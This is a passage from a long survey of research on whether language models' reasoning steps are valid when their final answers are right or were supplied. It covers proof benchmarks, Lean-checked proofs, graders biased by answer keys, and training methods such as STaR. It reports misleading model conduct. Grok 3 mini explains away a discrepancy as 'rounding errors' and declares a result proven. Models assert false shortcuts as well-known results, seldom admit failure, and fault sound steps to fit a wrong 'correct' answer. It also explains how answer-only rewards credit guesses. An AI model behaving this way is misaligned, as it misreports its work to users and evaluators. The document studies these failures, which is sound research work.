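R1 correctly showed that T ≥ 3 − S/3 and S ≥ 3, where S = ∛a + ∛b + ∛c. It then concluded that T ≥ 2, which doesn't follow, because a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller. When a = b = 1/8 and c = 64, for example, S is 5, and the valid part of the argument proves only that T is at least 1.33. The conclusion is still true (T is about 2.17 in this case and never falls below 2), so a grader who read only the last line would have accepted the proof.

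In one part of the corpus, 114 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, Dekoninck and colleagues added the final answer to the prompt whenever the problem had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs for almost 83% of these problems. They did not test a version without the answers, so it is unclear how much the answers helped, and the model may have seen some published solutions in training. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to write correct steps for a known answer.

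The prompt asked the models to say when they were unsure of a step, but they rarely admitted that they couldn't solve a problem. They did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those 114 came from o3.

Dekoninck and colleagues also used models as judges. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. But three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the others'. Giving the judge a complete reference solution, which contains far more information than a final answer, changed its accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, supplying the final answer also made little difference to finding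 faulty steps.

### A constant found by trial

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new olympiad-level problems. In about half of them, the model has to find the best constant in an inequality. In the rest, it has to choose the right relation between two expressions, such as ≥ or <. The question about the largest C in a + b ≥ C√(ab) is a simple example of the first type, and a model could approach it by trying a few pairs of numbers:

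| a | b | a + b | √(ab) | So C is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |

The lowest limit is 2, and a model that stops here and answers 2 is right. But the trials prove only that C can't be more than 2. They don't show that 2 works for every other pair of positive numbers. This takes one more line, which starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

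(√a − √b)² ≥ 0, so a + b − 2√(ab) ≥ 0

The trials are only part of a witness, like the route 0-2-1-3-4 without its distance labels. If the prompt supplied the 2, the model could skip the trials but would still have to find the missing line.

The same method can easily give a wrong answer. Suppose the problem asks for the largest C such that a² + 4b² ≥ C·ab for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 5 ≥ C, which suggests that the answer is 5. But a = 2 and b = 1 give 8 ≥ 2C, so C is at most 4, and 4 works because (a − 2b)² ≥ 0. When a guess from such a trial happens to be right, a reward based only on the final answer would give it as much credit as a proof.

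Sheng and colleagues had one model-based judge check the answer and four others check the steps. One of the four looks for conclusions drawn from a few convenient cases, like the trials above. The others look for logical gaps, unjustified rounding and calculation errors. A solution has to pass all five.

xAI's Grok 3 mini got the right final answer on 143 of 200 problems (71.5%), but only 12 of its 200 solutions (6.0%) were still counted as correct after judges checked the steps. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% with steps checked, and letting it write up to 40,000 tokens instead of 5,000 made no difference. o3 levelled off at around 31%.

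These scores depend on the judges. The judge for calculation errors matched human labels only 71% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for the other three. If many of that judge's mistakes were false alarms, Grok 3 mini's true score would be higher than 6%.

The Open Proof Corpus includes a geometry proof in which Grok 3 mini shows the same habit. The proof was meant to show that certain points always lie on the circle inscribed in a triangle. The model calculated their positions for one triangle, found them slightly off the circle, and attributed the discrepancy to "rounding errors". It then appealed to symmetry and declared the result true for all acute triangles. Because the model already had the expected result, it explained away a discrepancy that might have revealed a mistake.

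Sheng and colleagues found that o3-mini did improve when given the theorems that a solution needs. Its score with steps checked rose by up to 11 points. A relevant theorem supplies part of the argument, unlike the constant, which is only the conclusion.

### Newer models and harder proofs

The models that wrote the solutions in both studies date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later results are much better, often on harder problems.

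*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 problems that research mathematicians wrote in their own fields, 23 of them open research questions. The benchmark has since added newer models, which can search the web and use mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the proofs from 0 to 3. GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions in 49% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 32%.

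GPT-5.4 also scored 75% on final answers, but the 26-point difference doesn't measure how often it had a right answer and a wrong proof. The 49% covers all 77 problems, while the 75% covers only the 45 with follow-up questions. A follow-up can also be much easier than the main problem. One problem asks for a formula for the number of graphs of a certain type, valid for every g from 2 upwards. Its follow-ups ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000, and a program could find at least the first by counting. Across the benchmark, the correlation between follow-up scores and the graders' marks was 0.51, so final answers are a useful but rough guide to proof quality.

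The mistakes in these proofs are often hard to spot. Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed proof typically contains a single false claim or extra assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model states it confidently and sometimes calls it a well-known result. Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut, so agreement between models, like agreement between several attempts by one model, is weak evidence that a step is true.

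A program can find an incorrect step in a proof if the proof is written in a language the program can check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a logic language small enough to explain in a short prompt. In a typical problem in such a language, the model must prove r from the premises "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". It assumes p and derives r, assumes q and derives r, and then combines the two cases. The checker ignores small departures from the notation and reports the first real error.

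Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare scores on one of their easier proof-writing tasks with answer scores on MATH 500, a widely used set of competition problems:

| Model | Right answers on MATH 500 | Valid proofs in logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The gap is more than 50 points for GPT-4.1 and disappears for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with nearly equal answer scores can therefore differ greatly in their ability to write a proof, and a weak result for one model is little evidence of how a stronger one will do. Because the two columns come from different problems, they can't show how many right answers had faulty reasoning. Models still struggle with harder logic tasks. On one of them, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model has solved the most difficult ones.

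Many models had a sound overall plan for a proof but got individual steps wrong, much as models tracing graph algorithms usually choose the right method and then make mistakes carrying it out. Models also wrote inferences that they rejected when Arkoudas and Batzoglou showed them the same inferences in isolation. This is consistent with the finding that models are poor judges of their own proofs, because judging a whole proof requires finding the bad step first, and a model can fail to find a step that it would recognise as bad in isolation.

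### Proofs checked line by line

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, both with Lean versions.

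The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both are also defined for larger tables, and there are fast methods for computing the determinant. VP ≠ VNP means that any way of computing the permanent by addition and multiplication needs a number of operations that grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the table. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979, so mathematicians had a likely answer for 47 years without a proof.

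Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper on the claimed proof is 70 pages long and that its Lean version has about 73,000 lines. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean code for that proof has 17.4 million lines. Models can therefore write very long arguments in which every step is correct, and any general claim that they can't justify a known conclusion is now false.

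This doesn't show how often a model's steps are correct when nothing checks them. If a model wrote 73,000 lines without feedback and its errors were independent, it would need to average fewer than one error per 100,000 lines to have even a 50% chance of a flawless proof. A model working with Lean can be far less reliable and still succeed, because the checker identifies the line that fails and the model can try again. The finished proof contains no record of the failed attempts.

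AI-written proofs released without a complete check can contain errors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three for errors in less than a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, and found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

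These counts don't give an error rate, because they include only the errors that someone noticed within four days, and the 372 problems are a selection from about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. An error rate for unchecked proofs would have to include the attempts on the other problems, at least those that the model judged successful.

People can also check a model's argument. Aaronson describes a November 2026 paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that gives a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. The three say that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the argument. Proving that such an algorithm always works is a different task from carrying it out in words on a large graph, which the older models tested by Zhang and colleagues failed to do.

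### The printed proof and the Lean proof

Lean checks only the code, but most readers will see only the printed paper. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and this comparison was not mechanical. It also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. A false sentence in a printed proof could therefore go unnoticed even if every line of the code is correct.

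A printed proof can also be a poor explanation of a true theorem. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean version, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes this and some more specific complaints, including that the paper cites earlier work without explaining why it applies. Moshkovitz's complaints are about whether a reader can follow the proof, which Lean doesn't check.

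Lean also doesn't test whether a proof is faithful to how the model found it. Mathematicians don't usually expect this of each other's proofs, which tend to leave out failed attempts and lucky guesses. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the work.

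## Graders who know the answer: a test on physics solutions

Expert readers are scarce, so researchers usually ask another model to grade explanations in bulk. They often include the right answer in the grading prompt, assuming it will help the grader judge the steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested this assumption on physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Unlike the altered solutions in PRMBench, these contain only the models' own mistakes.

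The problems come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and have no list of options to guess from. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution to every question, without seeing the answer. The 237 solutions divide like this:

| Final answer | No false step | At least one false step |
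|---|---|---|
| Right | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 83 |

So 24 of the 154 solutions with a right answer, about 16%, contained a false step.

### Finding the first false step

The label for each flawed solution is its first false step, the earliest numbered step that contains a false statement about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier steps. This may not be the step that caused the wrong answer. In the example given to annotators, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer, but the correct label is still step 2. Choosing step 7 would require judging which mistake caused the wrong answer, and Yeadon and colleagues thought people would do that less reliably than finding the first false step.

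A solution can pass even if it tries an approach and drops it, as long as every statement along the way is true. It can also skip a derivation or include a plausible claim without support. Human judges were stricter with competition proofs and failed solutions for leaving out work. Some of the 130 solutions without a false step may therefore not fully justify their answers.

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after several rounds. The table shows how often the physicists and the models agreed, and how often pairs of people agreed in a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions:

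| Question | Physicists and models | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Is there a false step? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

The 51% agreement on the step is well above the 15% or so that random choice would give, but even experts often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong. Sometimes two neighbouring steps were both defensible choices, because an error can be implicit in one and explicit in the next. In the pilot, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat approaches that a solution tries and abandons.

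The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which label came from whom. These decisions set 42 of the 237 labels overall, but 16 of the 24 that marked a right answer as having a false step, so the most important group rests largely on one person's judgement. The right answers were also available during labelling. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the answer was right, in which case the count of 24 is too low.

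*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, instead has three annotators mark the first error in each solution and keeps only the labels that a majority agree on. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes many of the subtle errors that a good grader should find.

### What the hidden errors were

Most of the 24 hidden errors did little damage. Eight were in reasoning that the solution abandoned or in claims that it later corrected. In one, a model wrote that a matrix had rank one, then calculated the correct rank several steps later. Seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need. Another seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that happened not to change the result. For example, one solution used a wrong factor twice, and the error dropped out because the factor's square is 1.

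Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One question asked which parameter of a violin changes when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether it goes up or down. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the parameter was a resonance frequency. The mute's extra mass also lowers that frequency, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many numbers in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model claimed that two of them were exactly equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was correct.

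All 24 solutions fail a strict standard that requires every step to be true, but deleting or correcting a statement or two would apparently fix most of them. Under a looser standard, which requires only that the solution contain an argument supporting its answer, the failure rate among right answers falls from 16% to about 1% (2 of 154). The true rate could easily be several times higher, because the numbers are so small and omissions were allowed.

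### Grading with and without the answer

Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then graded the solutions by identifying the first false step in each, if there was one. They graded each solution twice, once with only the problem and the solution in the prompt and once with the right answer added. The second prompt described the answer as known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.

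The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Suppose 10 of 30 solutions contain a false step. A grader that flags 6 of those 10 and passes 15 of the other 20 has a balanced accuracy of

(6/10 + 15/20) / 2 = 0.675

A grader that flags every solution scores 0.5, and so does one that flags none. Without the answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, so it scored 0.525 even though it caught 97% of the flawed ones.

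Adding the right answer raised the average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. That looks like a large improvement in checking physics, but separating the solutions by their final answers shows where it came from. These are the approximate shares that the graders flagged, calculated from the published averages:

| Final answer | Steps | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
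| Wrong | At least one false | 65% | 95% |
| Right | At least one false | 52% | 44% |
| Right | None false | 35% | 24% |

A grader that has the right answer can tell, without reading the steps, that a solution with a wrong answer is flawed. Given the answer, Qwen3-32B caught 96% of these solutions and Fable 5 caught 99%, although their balanced accuracies without it were 0.528 and 0.844.

When a solution's final answer is right, graders can't find errors in its steps by comparing that answer with the supplied one. On the 24 solutions with hidden errors, the share that graders flagged fell by 0.083 when they were given the answer. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the supplied answer may have made no difference, but a substantial improvement is unlikely. The graders also flagged fewer clean solutions, and balanced accuracy on the 154 solutions with right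 answers rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. The supplied answer seems mainly to have made the graders more willing to accept solutions that agreed with it.

A program that compared only final answers would have flagged all 83 solutions with a wrong answer and passed the rest. Its balanced accuracy would have been (83/107 + 1) / 2 = 0.888, well above the graders' average, but it would have missed every hidden error.

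The answer did help the graders locate errors. They named the exact first false step in 26% of flawed solutions without the answer and in 38% with it. But they also flagged a step after the first false one more often, in 35% of cases instead of 21%. Graders located the first false step best, at 42%, when they committed to a verdict before seeing the answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, also scores graders separately on individual steps, whole solutions and first errors, because a grader can correctly judge a solution to be flawed for the wrong reason.

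### Supplying a wrong answer on purpose

Solutions with right answers may differ from those with wrong answers in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept the solutions fixed and changed only the answer labeled correct in the prompt. They tested seven of the eight graders this way.

For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the new prompt presented that same wrong answer as correct. The share of these solutions that the graders flagged was about 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer in the prompt, and 39 points lower than with no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without an answer and 19% when the prompt presented the wrong one as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, though a strong grader, also fell from 84% to 27%.

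In 177 cases, a grader working without the answer had identified the first false step in a solution. It passed only 2 of those solutions when the prompt then gave the true answer, but 98 (55%) when the prompt presented the wrong conclusion as correct.

For the reverse test, graders received 50 clean solutions, each with a wrong answer presented as correct. The flag rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the grader faulted an earlier step rather than the conclusion, even though none of the steps was labeled false. A grader that treats the conclusion as wrong may search for a step to fault, much as Claude invented a cosine to fit a suggested answer, but the experiment doesn't show what happened inside the graders.

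It makes sense for a grader to consider an answer it has reason to trust. In this collection, every solution with a wrong answer had a false step, but only 16% of those with a right answer did, so agreement with a reliable answer is good evidence that a solution is sound. It may even justify withdrawing a doubtful objection. But the graders' task was to find false steps, and a solution can contain one even when its final answer is right.

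The test also matters in practice because answer keys can be wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. If nobody had corrected the key, a model that reproduced one of those answers would have benefited from the same effect.

Graders don't always defer to the answer in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions and found that graders tended to side with their own knowledge when a reference contradicted it. When the replacement matched what a grader already believed, the grader followed it about as accurately as it followed the original. Graders can probably recall many such facts but can't easily work out the answer to a very hard physics question, so they may have had less reason to doubt the answer supplied in the physics test.

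### Grading explanations of a known answer

A model that is given the right answer and asked to explain it will nearly always end on that answer. A second model grading the explanations with the answer at hand therefore can't identify the bad ones by comparing answers. For this use, the relevant result from the physics test is the balanced accuracy of 0.597 on right-answer solutions, not the overall 0.796.

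This makes the graders a poor filter. If we kept only the right-answer solutions that the average grader passed, the share with a false step would fall from 16% to about 12%, whether or not the grader had the answer. We would keep about 112 solutions if the grader had the answer and about 97 if not. About three quarters of the solutions we threw away would have had no false step.

A stronger grader would do better but still make mistakes. Fable 5 passed 96% of clean solutions when it wasn't given the answer. The published figures imply that it flagged no more than about half of the hidden errors, so filtering with it would still leave a false step in at least about 9% of the solutions.

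These estimates come from solutions that models wrote without being given the answer. A model that works backwards from a supplied answer could make different errors, including choosing numbers to make the conclusion come out right. A grader who relies on the conclusion would probably find those errors harder to catch, but this experiment didn't test that.

One sensible precaution is to leave the answer out of the grading prompt, or to reveal it only after the grader has given a verdict. Another is to test a grader before choosing it, using solutions that have right answers but known false steps, and to check that it identifies the right step. Overall accuracy that includes solutions with wrong answers can make a grader look much better at judging reasoning than it is.

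### False steps before right answers in other subjects

It is hard to say whether 16% is typical, because other studies count different things. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied 437 solutions from ten models to questions about supplied passages. They call a step faithful if the passages support it or it follows logically from them. Despite the name, this is closer to a test of correctness, though a step that brings in a true outside fact also fails. Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended on the right answer. The equivalent figure in the physics study is 22% (24 of 107). But Pham and colleagues chose solutions on which three model graders had disagreed, so their figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

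*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) has 150 templates for engineering problems. A program fills in the numbers and calculates every intermediate value. Another program redoes the arithmetic in a model's solution and flags any result that doesn't follow from the numbers the model wrote. For example, it would flag a solution that gives 0.92979 to the power 2/3 as 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. Among the 11 models tested in the latest version, the share of right answers whose solutions had a flagged calculation ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B.

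The ranking partly reflects how much arithmetic each model shows. Qwen wrote about ten checkable calculations per solution and DeepSeek about three. Even so, some differences between models clearly can't be seen from final answers alone. Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same final-answer accuracy as DeepSeek (98.7% and 98.8%), but 14.3% of its solutions with right answers contained a flagged calculation.

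Long reasoning gives a model more room to make mistakes that don't affect its answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (*ReasoningFlow*, 2026) had models convert written reasoning into graphs, with an edge from each step to any later step that uses it, and checked whether each false step led to a final answer. For three reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, an average of 79.6% of false steps did not lead to a final answer, usually because the model backtracked or corrected itself. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one. For DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at such length, 60% of the false steps on science questions led to a wrong answer.

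The 6.0% is less certain than the 79.6%. When a different model drew the graphs of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning, the share of unused false steps stayed at about 90%, but the share leading to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%.

The results differ partly because the studies start from different totals:

| Study | Out of all | Share that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | solutions with a right answer | contain a false step | 15.6% |
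| Gull and colleagues | solutions with a right answer | contain a flagged calculation | 0.6% to 23.2%, by model |
| Yeadon and colleagues | solutions with a false step | end on the right answer | 22.4% |
| Pham and colleagues | solutions with an unsupported step | end on the right answer | 49.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | false steps | lead to a right answer | 6.0% |

### What automatic checks miss

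All these figures also depend on how well a person or model recognises a false step. Lee and colleagues used a model to find the errors and then checked 153 of its flags by hand. They judged 61% to be clear errors, 19% to be errors to some extent and 20% not to be errors. This check can't show how many false steps the model missed.

On the passages in GRACE, the best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 81.5 for judging individual steps, and the smallest untrained models scored around 50. Pham and colleagues also rewarded models during training for steps that an automatic grader accepted. For their smallest model, the share of steps rated as supported rose to 74.6%, compared with 63.6% when the reward depended only on the answer. But Qwen3.5-27B, which produced these ratings, had also helped label the automatic grader's training data, so part of the gain may come from the model learning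 to write steps that Qwen rates as supported.

Checking arithmetic is more dependable, though it can catch only some errors. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 errors that Gull and colleagues' program flagged. But even together, the program and a model that graded the remaining steps found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct final answers.

The hardest errors to catch were false rules with correct numbers. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each without changing a digit. One solution calculated the hydraulic radius of a water channel, which is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P. With A = 6.48 and P = 7.5, the altered step read

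R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864

The formula is upside down, but the division and the answer are right. Applying the formula as written would give 1.157. The programs' checks caught none of the 60 altered rules. Four model graders were given a correct solution in the prompt for comparison. Grok 4.6 caught 22 of the altered rules, GPT-5 caught 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro caught 16 of the 51 for which it returned a verdict. The same graders caught between 43 and 52 of 60 errors that changed a single digit.

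## Training models on explanations of known answers

Several training methods have a model explain answers it was given, and models improve when trained on these explanations. This is the best evidence that steps written for a known answer are useful. Nearly all of it comes from the trained model's final answers, with very little on whether the explanations were correct.

### How STaR works

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with known answers but no steps, and about ten worked examples that did have steps. Each round of training goes like this:

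1. The model reads the worked examples and tries every question, writing steps and then an answer.
2. If the answer is right, the steps go into the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the question again with the correct answer marked in the prompt, and writes new steps. These go into the training set only if they end in the correct answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on this set. They remove the marked answers from the prompts, as if the model had solved every question without help.
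5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round.

Without the third step, the model never trains on a question it can't already solve, and eventually it stops improving.

The table shows final-answer accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
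| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without supplied answers | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with supplied answers | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from solutions the model wrote without being given the answer. On CommonsenseQA, training with supplied answers added 3.7 percentage points, or about 45 of 1,221 questions. That brought GPT-J almost level with a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. On GSM8K, the model trained with supplied answers solved only about eight more of the 1,319 problems, and it had ten extra rounds of training, which may explain even that small gain.

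GPT-J could rarely use a supplied answer on GSM8K. By the end of training, its unaided solutions covered 28.2% of the training problems, and supplying the answers added another 0.5%, less than 1% of the problems it had failed. For the rest, it wrote steps that didn't end in the correct answer, although the answer was in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, supplying the answer led it to write steps ending in the correct answer for about 39% of the questions it had failed.

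Supplied answers helped much more in a third test, adding two numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. The model learned several lengths of number at once with supplied answers, but without them it had to master each length before making progress on the next.

This is probably because the answer to a sum contains most of the steps. For 47 + 38, the steps record a 5 and a carry of 1, then an 8, so a model given 85 only has to work out the carry. The answer to a word problem contains much less of the reasoning.

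### Whether the explanations were correct

Zelikman and colleagues assumed that steps ending in a right answer are better than steps ending in a wrong one. That is reasonable on average, but they didn't count how many of the explanations were correct, and no program can check an argument about everyday life.

Some of the published explanations reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One question asked where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options included an airport and a train station, and the official answer was the train station. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." This version of the model had been trained with marked answers and had apparently learned that the marked option is always correct. A filter that checks only the final answer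 would keep this explanation.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank explanations of the same right answers. Participants were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanation above the original model's than the reverse. But the version of STaR in this survey had trained without supplied answers, so the result is not evidence about explanations written for supplied answers.

In another experiment, the researchers made the model's attempts more random instead of supplying answers, so that it would reach more right answers by itself. It did, but often with incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on these solutions were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the steps became nonsense and the model stopped improving. Training on false steps can therefore harm a model, even though the maze models learned well from traces of the wrong maze.

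### Explanations written to teach

Later methods use supplied answers in reinforcement learning. An outcome reward can't teach a model anything about a problem when all its attempts fail, because they all get the same reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, have the model explain the correct answer and then treat the explanation as a successful attempt. They argue that a useful explanation must be something the model could plausibly have written unaided, and that it must make the correct answer more likely. For a question q with correct answer a, steps c₁ are better than steps c₂ if

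p(a given q and c₁) > p(a given q and c₂)

Zhou and colleagues report that the model's explanations contain more correct steps than its ordinary attempts, and that training on these explanations works better than training on expert solutions, especially on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. These results are evidence that supplying the answer helps, but the paper's criterion doesn't require the steps to be true. In the six-node graph, the false sum 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 makes the right answer more likely than the true sum 1 + 8 + 3 = 12 does.

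Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model purely to explain. It receives a problem and its solution, which seems to be a short write-up rather than a bare answer, and writes the reasoning that connects them. Its reward has two parts:

reward = (how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation) − λ × (how far the explanation departs from what the student would have written)

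The number λ sets the weight of the second part of the reward, a penalty computed with the student seeing only the problem. Without this penalty, the teacher could score well by repeating the solution. The reward depends on both the average over the whole explanation and its worst point, so even one large leap in reasoning significantly lowers it.

The penalty might also discourage invented numbers. A student that reads the graph correctly is likely to write 8 as the weight of the edge between nodes 2 and 3, so the teacher would be penalized for writing 7. But the penalty depends only on how likely the student is to write each step, so it doesn't discourage false steps that the student would have written anyway, and it heavily penalizes true steps that the student would have been unlikely to write.

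Cetin and colleagues trained students starting from Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 39.2% on three benchmarks covering competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Training on about 17,000 solutions from much larger reasoning models raised the average to 46.6%, and training on the small teacher's explanations raised it to 49.5%. With only 1,000 examples, students averaged 42.4% using the larger models' solutions and 47.4% using the small teacher's explanations. The small teacher's explanations were evidently good training material, although nobody reports how many of their steps were correct.

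Goncharov and colleagues found the opposite with DeepSeek V4. Students learned less from its explanations of supplied answers than from its unaided solutions. But Goncharov and colleagues only prompted their teacher, while Cetin and colleagues trained theirs on how well a student followed its explanations. That may account for the different results, though the experiments also differ in many other ways.

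### GPT-4's graph solutions, filtered by answer

Researchers can also use a correct answer to filter a model's solutions without showing it to the model. The *GraphWiz* project built GraphInstruct, a training set for nine graph tasks, this way. GPT-4 made three attempts at each of 27,000 problems, 3,000 per task, and the researchers kept solutions that ended in the right answer. Fewer than 8,000 samples remained, with fewer than 100 for maximum flow.

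The filter is strict for maximum flow, where a guessed number is nearly always wrong, but it is very lenient for yes-or-no questions. The chance that three random guesses include a right one is

1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 yes-or-no problems and guesses on the other 80. After one attempt at each, a filter that checks only final answers keeps the 20 solutions and about 40 correct guesses, so about two thirds of what it keeps has no valid reasoning behind it.

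GPT-4 can't simply have made a new random guess on each attempt. Five of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers, and random guessing would have produced a right answer for about 13,000 of the 15,000 problems in those five. GPT-4 may have repeated the same wrong answers. But even its scores on the test problems for these tasks, which generally had larger graphs, imply over 9,000 right answers from a single attempt at each of the 15,000. The researchers probably removed some solutions for other reasons, so the share of lucky guesses is hard to estimate.

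They then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the surviving solutions, had it try each of the 27,000 problems 30 times, and again kept varied solutions with right answers. The final set has 72,785 solutions to 17,158 problems. The table shows how Llama 2 did on 400 test problems per task after fine-tuning on answers alone or on these solutions, next to GPT-4 with two worked examples:

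| Task | Answers alone | Filtered solutions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle detection | 73.8% | 94.8% | 52.5% |
| Connectivity | 83.8% | 87.0% | 62.8% |
| Shortest path | 11.8% | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Maximum flow | 24.3% | 24.5% | 7.8% |
| Path through every node | 59.8% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Smaller graph inside a larger one | 54.8% | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 44.7% | 57.4% | 43.8% |

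The result for cycles is hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, in which training a student model on GPT-4's steps did almost nothing to improve its cycle detection. Here, GPT-4 had to find the answers itself, the filter removed its failures, and the second model added many more solutions. With these additions, GPT-4's steps were a good starting point for training on the task. They produced no gain on maximum flow, where almost none had passed the filter.

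### A right conclusion with invented edges

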